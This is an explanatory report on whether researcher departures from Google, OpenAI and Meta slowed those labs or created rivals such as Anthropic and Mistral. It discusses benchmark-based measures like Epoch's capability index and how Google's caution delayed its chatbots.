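# Whether Researcher Departures Slowed Frontier AI Labs or Created New Rivals

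## Who left which AI labs, and why does it matter whether the labs slowed?

A frontier lab is a company whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world at the time. Only a handful of companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as of late 2026. Since 2017, groups of senior researchers have repeatedly left frontier labs to found companies or join competitors. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic. The effect of these departures on the parent lab, meaning the lab the researchers left, matters beyond the companies involved. If losing key people slows a lab, employees who worry about AI can slow its development by leaving, without any new law. If the lab barely slows, or if those who leave build a second lab, employees may not have that option.

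### What a frontier lab does and what it needs

A frontier lab trains large models, sells access to them, and spends much of the money on training the next ones. The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A training program adjusts the strengths of these connections when the model makes mistakes. Most of today's leading models use a design called the transformer, which compares all the parts of a passage with one another instead of reading strictly word by word. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in a 2017 paper, "Attention Is All You Need", and they are the first group of departures discussed below.

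In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text or other data, for instance by guessing the next word. In later stages, known as post-training, developers turn that general predictor into something people can use. For example, they train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that turn out well), to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining. The kind of specialist whose departure would hurt a lab most may therefore have changed between 2020 and 2024.

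All of this takes data, specialised staff and compute, which is the computing power used to run experiments, train models and serve users. The same report estimates that acquiring enough of each to develop one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The companies operate on a much larger scale than any one system requires. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for compute, based on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

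Headcount alone is a poor guide to what an AI lab can do, since OpenAI set off the current race despite being much smaller than Google. In 2023 the data firm Glass.ai estimated from LinkedIn profiles that Google had 7,133 people working on AI. OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers in a staff of roughly 375, according to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) reprinted.

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists what the most sought-after researchers bring: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other sought-after scientists. When such a researcher leaves, the lab loses that judgement but keeps its chips, code, trained models and most of its staff. How far the lab slows depends on whether the judgement is scarcer than what it keeps, and people who disagree about the effect of departures very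 often disagree about this.

### The four departures

| Who left | When | Parent lab | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer's eight authors | 2017–2023 | Google | Seven to startups of their own, among them Cohere, Character.AI and Essential AI; one to OpenAI |
| The seven founders of Anthropic | 2020–21 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, authors of LLaMA | 2023 | Meta | Mistral AI, with Arthur Mensch from Google's DeepMind |
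| Safety and research leaders, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Mira Murati | May–September 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic and two new companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab |

The eight Google researchers behind the transformer paper left the company over more than six years. Illia Polosukhin left early in 2017, before the paper came out. Noam Shazeer, a Google veteran of two decades, left in October 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Llion Jones, the last of the eight, told Bloomberg in July 2023 that he was leaving too, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Researcher Who Helped Write Landmark Paper Is Leaving Google* (2023). Not all of them set out to compete with Google. Polosukhin started a blockchain company, and Jakob Uszkoreit started a biotechnology firm.

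Anthropic's founders left within a much shorter period. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years, along with "a handful" of colleagues. Amodei had helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set OpenAI's research direction with Sutskever. OpenAI understood that the group's new project would probably focus more on research and less on products. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other co-founders, whom the investment firm InterCapital names as Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.

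Mistral is the smallest case by number of people. Meta lost two of the three founders and Google one. According to the French engineering school École Polytechnique (2023), Lample was one of the creators of LLaMA, the language model Meta unveiled in February 2023. Mensch had spent nearly three years at Google's DeepMind. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* dates the company's founding to April 2023 and its first hire to 5 June. Eight days after that hire, Mistral closed a funding round of more than $100 million, which BNN Bloomberg called one of the largest seed rounds ever for a European company of its kind. Its first model didn't come out until late September, so the June investors were mostly backing the three founders and their plan.

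The 2024 exits from OpenAI followed a crisis in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the main people behind the dismissal, left the following May and founded Safe Superintelligence. Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, left for Anthropic the same month, and Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went there in August. Schulman's exit left OpenAI with three of its 11 original founders, according to *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). On 25 September, three more leaders announced they were leaving: Murati (chief technology officer), Bob McGrew (chief research officer) and Barret Zoph (a vice president of research). Altman said the three had decided independently of one another, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*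 (2024). Murati later founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Zoph joined her there.

Most of these people went on building AI somewhere else, so their departures are an imperfect guide to what happens when researchers leave and stop building AI, as some campaigners now want. They also left alone or in small groups, and no frontier lab in the table lost half its research staff in a month.

### What can follow a departure

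The parent lab may slow down when researchers leave, because projects lose people who know why earlier attempts failed, successors spend months learning what those people knew, and one prominent exit can prompt others. A former OpenAI employee told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI would be a different company without Sutskever, or without its president, Greg Brockman. That remark alone doesn't show whether OpenAI slowed down.

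A lab may also carry on because it replaces the people it lost. When OpenAI announced Amodei's exit, it also gave Murati a wider role over research, product and partnerships. When Murati left, Altman made several new appointments the same day. Schulman wrote on leaving that OpenAI and his old teams would "continue to thrive without me." His courteous farewell is weak evidence, and so are the appointments, since a lab can quickly name a new head of research without replacing the old one's judgement. But a growing lab has many people to promote and plenty of money to hire more, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had grown enormously in the months before Murati left.

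A third possibility is that the departures create a new rival. A spinout, meaning a company founded by people who have just left an existing firm in the same industry, adds another team with its own investors and compute. Established labs may also release models sooner, spend more or take bigger risks to stay ahead of it. The pattern is older than AI. Axios' *Investing in the "AI mafias"* (2023) describes how the "traitorous eight" left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory in the 1950s to start Fairchild Semiconductor, and how two of them later left Fairchild to start Intel.

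Finally, another large company may absorb the leavers. Sometimes it hires them directly, as Anthropic did with Leike and Schulman. Sometimes it waits until they have a startup and then makes a licensing acqui-hire, in which it takes on the founders and staff and pays to license the technology without buying the company. Google paid more than $2 billion to get Shazeer back this way, along with part of the Character.AI team. In June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took on the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, who co-wrote the transformer paper with Shazeer. That same month Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, having first left in 2021 and returned in 2024. The apparent effect of a departure can therefore depend on when it is assessed.

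### Why a slower parent lab need not mean slower AI

More than one of these effects can follow from a single departure, and they can pull in opposite directions. To see how, separate the pace of one lab from the pace of the frontier. The world first gets a model of a given ability when the *fastest* lab builds one. If T_A is the date on which lab A would get there, T_B the date for lab B, and so on, then the date that matters to the world is

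T = min(T_A, T_B, …).

In a hypothetical case, lab A would reach a certain level of ability in month 12 and lab B in month 14. Several leading researchers then leave A, which delays it by six months, to month 18. B still reaches that level in month 14, so the departures delay the frontier by only two months.

If the leavers instead join B and save it three months, B arrives in month 11. Lab A has still slowed by half a year, but the model exists one month earlier than if nobody had left. The same could happen if the leavers founded a lab that was quick enough. Even if A had replaced its leavers at once, a fast new competitor could have made the model arrive earlier without any lab slowing.

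The sum is too simple because it treats each lab's date as independent, when labs respond to one another. Lab B may move faster because Lab A is close behind, and ease off if A slows. B may also borrow methods that A has published, and have less to borrow once A slows. These links could make the delay at the frontier larger than the sum implies, or could speed up progress there instead.

A lab can fall behind without slowing down if a competitor starts improving faster. Scores that put many models on one scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, can show that a lab has dropped in the ranking, but they can't by themselves show that it dropped because certain people left.

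### Why the answer matters to AI employees

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how his resignation drew attention to AI safety. Coxon said that many former colleagues shared his worry but had accepted that the race was happening, and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Their acceptance rests partly on the empirical belief that the departure of one person, or even a group, would not change the pace.

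A month later the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged them to leave anyway. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough. It grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. The essay also argues that non-profit groups such as LawZero, which Bengio founded to build safer kinds of AI, need researchers, and that a person who moves there adds to safety work whether or not the old employer slows down. Only the first argument depends on the history of the four departures.

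The usual objection to quitting is that the lab will hire someone nearly as good who cares less about the danger, and the cautious employee will no longer be there when decisions come up. This objection is strong if labs replace leavers quickly. It is much weaker for people who take years to replace, though perhaps not for other employees. If leavers start a frontier lab, even one they intend to run carefully, that is a bigger worry than their replacement at the old one.

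A walkout at one AI lab faces the same problem as a lab that slows down by itself, because competitors can keep going. In July 2026 more than 1,200 staff of frontier AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They argued that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise reported that no lab can risk slowing down alone. For the same reason, some proposals would have researchers at several labs stop work together.

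Employees may also have influence without leaving. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from staff and investors helped bring him back within days. The staff were defending their chief executive, not asking for caution, so the episode is weak evidence of how management would respond to a demand to slow down. It does suggest that a lab's leaders take the prospect of losing staff seriously. How seriously they should take it depends on how much past departures have harmed labs.

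How much a departure hurts a lab may change. Labs are racing to automate AI research, and many people in the industry expect that models will soon be able to improve with little human help. Automation could make each researcher less necessary. So far, though, companies are paying extraordinary sums for the few people who know how to direct the work, and while that lasts, those people may be harder to replace than anyone who left between 2017 and 2024.

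## How can one tell whether departures set an AI lab back?

A departure set a lab back if the lab's later models were worse, or came out later, than they would have been had the researchers stayed. Half of that comparison is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe it. If S is the score of the lab's best model a year after the departure, and S\* is the score it would have reached with its old staff, then the effect of the departure is

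S − S\*.

Public data can supply S, but S\* has to be a guess. One guess is that the lab would have kept improving at its old pace, and another is that it would have kept its old position among its competitors. The first can be badly wrong if the whole industry speeds up, and the second if a leading lab was about to lose its lead anyway.

### Generations, papers and test scores

The simplest measure is the time between model generations, but it can mislead because companies decide for themselves what counts as a generation. If a lab used to release a new generation every year and takes two years after its head of research leaves, the longer gap might suggest that the departure set it back. Elon Musk's company xAI, which wasn't the parent lab in any of the four cases, shows the problem with this measure. By Epoch AI's dates, xAI released Grok 3 in April 2025 and Grok 4 three months later.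 Thirteen months after that, it had only reached Grok 4.6. That looks like a stall, but Grok 4.6 scores about nine points higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a larger gain than from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Counting papers makes more sense for universities, where papers are much of the output. A frontier lab mainly produces models, and it has good reason to keep its best methods from competitors. If it publishes fewer papers after a departure, it may have lost its best authors or become more secretive. Paper counts also don't show who benefits from the research. For example, Google published the transformer paper, which gave every other lab a better design.

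Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test models, are closer to what a lab is trying to improve. But Epoch AI says benchmarks usually saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, in one to three years, and the departures from Google alone spanned more than six. Scores also need a reference point because most labs improve every year. The most useful measure is therefore the gap between a lab's best model and the best model available at the time, on a scale that covers many benchmarks and several years.

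### How Epoch AI turns 41 benchmarks into one score

The ECI is the best public attempt at such a scale. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method. Google DeepMind, one of the labs the index ranks, funded that research, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. The code is public, so anyone can check it.

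The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the score to expect from the model on that benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model's score should rise from 39% to 59% as its ECI goes from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same improvement should raise the score from 25% to 72%.

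A computer program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Two models that were never given the same test can be compared if other models were given both tests. The program uses no information about a model's release date, maker or compute, so the steady rise in scores over time comes from the test results rather than from an assumption.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a difference of 20 points is as big as the difference between those two models. According to Epoch, when the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

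Every score except the two fixed ones has a 90% credible interval. If the method's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the true score lies inside it. The interval is 145.3 to 148.5 for Grok 4 and 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4, a much older model.

A single number can describe a model surprisingly well, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. But the number is an imperfect summary, and two of its flaws matter a good deal for the history of departures.

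### Early models and Claude

The standard index leaves out models from before 2023 because few of them have scores on enough of the same benchmarks. For one analysis of trends, Epoch AI added some of them by requiring only three benchmark scores instead of the usual four, and warned readers to treat the results cautiously. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia's language model, runs from 94 to 127, which is wider than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic's founders and most of the transformer's authors left their labs before 2023, so the index can't show how far ahead OpenAI or Google was at the time.

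The other flaw concerns Anthropic, the most successful company that any of the leavers founded. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed benchmark data using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. One combination, general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker one reflected strength at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, together with weakness at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that stood out most on it were all versions of Claude.

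Ho and colleagues found something similar. Claude models did better than expected from their ECI scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A general index may therefore underrate Claude for the work Anthropic cares about most. However, the second dimension was only borderline significant, and the bias can't be very large, since Claude Fable 5 held the record on the index as of 1 September 2026. Epoch also publishes a version for software engineering alone, but rescales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using the software engineering version for long-term trends.

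Developers can skew any index of this kind. They report some of the scores themselves and can choose flattering ones, and they can train models to do well on particular tests. Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards, which help with selective reporting but less with training for the tests.

### Point gap and release lag

Two simple measures turn ECI scores into a distance from the frontier. The *point gap* is the number of points between a lab's new model and the best model available from any lab on the new model's release date. The *release lag* is the time between the first model from any lab to reach a given score and the lab's own model that reaches it.

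Grok 4 scored 146.91 and came out on 9 July 2025. The best model that day was OpenAI's o3-pro, at 147.51, so the point gap was 0.6. The first model to score at least 146.91 was OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.06 and came out on 16 April. The release lag was therefore 84 days. The same sums for two other models give a rather different picture:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Best model that day | Point gap | Release lag |
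|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 19 September 2024 | 129.07 | o1-mini, 136.64 | 7.6 | 91 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 146.91 | o3-pro, 147.51 | 0.6 | 84 days |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 17 February 2026 | 152.09 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22 | 4.1 | 91 days |

All three models were about three months late, but their point gaps differ by a factor of more than ten. The timing of Qwen2.5-72B's release was unlucky, because OpenAI had released o1-mini a week earlier and raised the record by more than 6 points in one day. If Alibaba had released the same model ten days sooner, its gap would have been 0.9 points.

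The opposite happens when the frontier stands still. GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51 at the end of February 2024. A lab that released a model scoring 126 the day before Claude 3 Opus came out would have trailed GPT-4 by only 0.2 points, but its release lag would have been more than eleven months. Both figures would be correct, so someone who reported only one could make the lab look either nearly level with the leader or about a year behind.

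A third option is to draw a straight line through the record-setting models and find when the line reached a given score. On Epoch's current line, Grok 4 was about 7 weeks behind and Grok 4.20 about 20 weeks. This method smooths out sudden jumps and long pauses, but it only works if a straight line describes the frontier well.

Small revisions to the scores can also change the release lag a lot. In Epoch's earlier set, o3 scored 146.76 and Grok 4 scored 147.42, so the first model to reach Grok 4's level was o3-pro, in June 2025. That makes the lag 29 days instead of 84, although Grok 4's own score differs by only half a point between the two sets. At the top of its credible interval, Grok 4 would have been the best model in the world. Release dates can also be revised. The earlier table dated Mistral 7B's release eight months later than the current one does.

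A fair comparison also uses only models that beat the lab's own previous best, because labs release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. For example, xAI's Grok 4 Fast came out two months after Grok 4 and scored 2 points lower, but it was not a setback.

### The frontier sped up in 2024

The frontier began to move about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch has measured the change in two ways:

| Analysis | Earlier pace | Later pace | How it divides the data |
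|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | One line that bends on 8 April 2024 |
| March 2023 to September 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |

The two analyses differ partly because the one covering 2021 to 2025 includes the uncertain early models, while the newer one starts with GPT-4 and includes the eleven months when the record barely moved. They also treat the arrival of reasoning models differently. One fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows the frontier to jump. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the reasoning line started nearly 5 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The other analysis fits a single line with a bend, which can only show such a jump as a steeper slope.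 The exact date of the bend is unreliable, since its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

Lewis (2026) suspects in *General capability* that part of the apparent acceleration comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly about mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If developers start testing what their models have just become good at, progress will look faster. Lewis also objects that the distances between ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes, whereas the order of the models is more reliable. That is a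 reason to prefer the release lag, which depends only on order and dates, though near-ties like the one between Grok 4 and o3 remain a problem.

An industry-wide speed-up can hide a setback. Imagine a lab that improved by 6 points a year until several of its leaders left at the start of 2024. With them it would have matched the new pace of 14 points a year, but without them it manages 10. Compared with its own past, the lab has sped up by 4 points a year, and the departures seem to have done no harm. Its competitors have sped up by 8. Subtracting one change from the other gives the right answer:

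(10 − 6) − (14 − 6) = −4 points a year.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the lab would have sped up as much as its competitors if nobody had left, which is plausible only for some labs. The 2024 exits from OpenAI are especially hard to judge by a before-and-after comparison because they happened in the same year as the speed-up.

The pace also affects how small a setback the index can detect. At 14 points a year, a three-month delay leaves a lab about 3.5 points behind where it would otherwise have been, which is roughly the width of Grok 4's credible interval. At the old pace, the same delay left a lab 1.5 points behind, and GPT-4's interval is six times as wide as that. A three-month delay might therefore just be visible in 2025, but would have been too small to detect in 2023.

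### What else changes when people leave

Compute is probably the biggest confounder, meaning something else that affects the lab's results at the same time and that one could mistake for the effect of the departure. Ho and colleagues model a system's capability as

C = k log F + b,

where F is the amount of compute used in training, k is the benefit from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. Losing good researchers should mostly lower b. The lab can make up for that by raising F. With their average estimate of k, tripling the training compute is worth about four months of frontier progress (three to five months across the model families they studied). So a lab that loses people and opens a large data centre in the same year could fall four months behind on methods without any sign of it in its scores. One would like to subtract the compute and look at b alone, but the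 leading labs mostly don't publish F.

Whether to count new hires when assessing a departure depends on what one is trying to measure. If a lab replaces its head of research within a month and carries on, the departure did little damage, partly because of the replacement. That net result is what matters to an employee wondering whether leaving would slow the lab. But it is misleading if the lab would have hired the same people anyway.

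The result also depends on when one assesses the lab. Researchers who left in May may have done most of the work on a model released in October, yet the public will see it as proof that the lab is fine without them. Waiting two years avoids this problem, but by then the lab has new staff, several times the compute, and perhaps a new strategy. There is no correct waiting time, and a conclusion that changes depending on whether one waits six months or eighteen is weak.

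People also leave labs that are already in trouble. A failing project or a fight over strategy can both slow a lab and drive out its researchers, in which case the departures didn't cause the slowdown. The boardroom crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, for instance, could have disrupted research even if everyone had stayed. Economists who study academic science sometimes avoid this problem by looking at researchers who died suddenly, since their deaths were unrelated to how well the work was going, but departures from frontier labs were not random in that way.

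The ECI also leaves out some strong models, including ones the public never sees, because it covers a model only if enough benchmark results are available. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a score on Epoch's cybersecurity index but no ECI score. A lab will seem slower than it is if it holds back a finished model for months of safety testing or because the model costs too much to run, and faster if it rushes models out to reassure investors after a departure.

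### Why the standard statistical methods fall short

An event study compares what happened before and after many similar events, aligned by date. If 50 labs had each lost a research chief, one could average their scores from two years before the loss to two years after it, and each lab's peculiarities would mostly cancel out. But there are only four cases here, and the departures from Google have no single date.

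A synthetic control needs only one event. It compares the affected lab with a weighted blend of unaffected labs, say 60% of lab B and 40% of lab C, with the weights chosen so that the blend matches the affected lab's scores before the departure. The blend's later scores serve as the estimate of S\*. The method requires a long record from before the departure and several comparable labs that the departure didn't affect.

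Frontier AI has neither a long record of scores nor comparison labs unaffected by the departures. The reliable part of the index starts in 2023, and each lab has only a few useful data points. xAI, for example, raised its own best score just six times between December 2024 and August 2026. The comparison labs are affected because they hire the people who leave. When Jan Leike and John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, their arrival would have improved Anthropic's results, so using those results to estimate how OpenAI would have done had they stayed would overstate OpenAI's loss.

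Chance is hard to rule out as well. The usual check is to pretend that each comparison lab had suffered the departure and see whether the real case stands out. With five comparison labs, the real case would still have a one-in-six chance of being the most extreme by luck. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem with far more data. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but when the pace hadn't changed, it still falsely indicated a change 38% of the time on average. A departure that slowed one lab by a fifth would be much harder to detect than a doubling across the whole industry.

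Monthly test scores for unreleased models, along with the compute and staff assigned to each project, would show whether work slowed after particular people left and whether it was already slowing. Outsiders must rely on release dates, ECI scores and insiders' accounts of why projects succeeded or failed.

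## Did Google lose its lead because the transformer's authors left?

The departures probably weren't the main reason Google lost its lead. Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT, but its executives refused to release it, which is why Noam Shazeer, the best known of the transformer's eight authors, left in 2021. Google caught up with OpenAI before any of the eight returned. However, one of them had joined OpenAI, where he worked on the reasoning models that put Google behind again.

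### What the paper contributed and where its authors went

Before 2017, the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word after another. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so these networks couldn't make full use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence. For every word, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

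Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole passage, d_k is the length of each key, and the softmax function produces the weights. Advisor Perspectives gives the example "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." When processing "it", the network can give "animal" a large weight. If the last word were "wide", "street" should get the large weight instead. The comparisons for all the words can run at the same time.

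On a standard English-to-French test, the transformer scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The previous best system, a combination of several models, scored 41.3 and took about fifty times as much computing to train. Training the transformer took three and a half days on eight chips, so any serious lab could afford to repeat it.

The authors declared that they had contributed equally, and recorded in a footnote what each of them had done. The table lists those parts alongside each author's departure:

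| Author | Part in the work | Left Google | First destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Built the first models with Vaswani | 2017 | NEAR (blockchain) |
| Aidan Gomez | Built the team's main software with Kaiser | 2019 | Cohere (language models for businesses) |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Built the team's main software with Gomez | 2021 | OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrence with attention | 2021 | Inceptive (biotechnology) |
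| Ashish Vaswani | Designed and built the first models | 2021 | Adept, later Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | Tested and tuned many variants | 2021 | Adept, later Essential AI |
| Noam Shazeer | Devised the form of attention in the formula above | 2021 | Character.AI |
| Llion Jones | Wrote the first version of the code | 2023 | Sakana AI |

Five of the transformer's eight authors left Google in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If losing them damaged Google's research, its models should have been weaker from about 2022. Google was already reluctant to release chatbots before they left.

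### The chatbots Google didn't release

In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers judged whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two questions. People averaged 86%, and none of the existing chatbots in the comparison scored above 56%.

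Google didn't let outsiders try its chatbot Meena. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) gives the difficulty of making the model safe and unbiased as the reason. The team had wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said Google's leaders rejected the idea because Meena didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

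Shazeer then joined Daniel De Freitas, the engineer who had started the project, and the team built a much larger successor called LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). That was about 50 times as many as Meena had and not far short of the 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3. Google trained LaMDA for nearly 58 days on 1,024 of its own chips, so the company can't have lacked compute or research ambition.

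De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to open the chatbot to outside researchers, build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives wouldn't approve a public version. When the pair prepared to leave, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021. This account comes from Fox Business, which relied largely on unnamed people. Shazeer said much the same in public, saying they thought they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup." A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe to use every day.

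Work on LaMDA continued after De Freitas and Shazeer left. The LaMDA paper, published in January 2022, listed 60 authors, and only those two had a note saying they had done the work while at Google. Google considered releasing a version that May, but dropped the plan after an engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that LaMDA was sentient. So a year before ChatGPT's rise, Google still had the chatbot and the same reasons for not releasing it.

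### From emergency to first place

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month Google was treating it as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), which cited the New York Times. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which it based partly on technology that De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind.

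Scores on the ECI from Epoch AI cover what followed:

| Google model | Release date | ECI | Best model from another lab that day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 17 May 2023 | 114.72 | GPT-4, 126.19 | −11.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13 December 2023 | 116.93 | GPT-4, 126.19 | −9.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 127.17 | GPT-4o, 128.80 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 136.19 | o1, 142.67 | −6.5 |
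| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | o1, 142.67 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.29 | +2.8 |

PaLM 2-L was the largest model in its family, yet it scored only about two points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's older and cheaper line. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 106 to 127 that reaches slightly above GPT-4's score. But Gemini 1.0 Pro was nearly as far behind seven months later, so the gap was probably real, even though Gemini 1.0 Pro wasn't the largest Gemini model.

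Google first passed GPT-4's score in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4 came out. The delay may have been shorter, because Epoch's data have no score for Gemini Ultra, the larger model that Google released that February. Catching up was also easier because the record rose slowly. Between PaLM 2-L and the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose by only 2.6 points, while Google's best score rose by 12.5.

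The gap opened again when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Google's first reasoning model in the index, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was 6.5 points behind OpenAI's o1. Ten weeks later, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place and held it for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3. Gemini 3 Pro later led for 23 days. Both leads were small, and measurement error could account for much of them, so Google in 2025 is better described as level with OpenAI than ahead of it.

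Two weeks after Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

### Missing people, caution or a divided company?

Five of the transformer's eight authors left Google in 2021, and by 2023 its models were well behind. This timing is the best evidence that losing them hurt Google. But OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, when six of the eight still worked at Google. Employing most of the inventors didn't prevent a much smaller competitor from building one of the most important early models on their design. The 2021 departures also couldn't have caused Google to withhold Meena in 2020.

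Caution explains Google's lack of a chatbot much better than the departures do. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched one a few months after ChatGPT anyway, and that its own "still had a lot of issues" at the time. As chief executive, he had an interest in describing a defeat as prudence, but his claim has some support, because Google's AI search summaries later included advice to eat glue and rocks.

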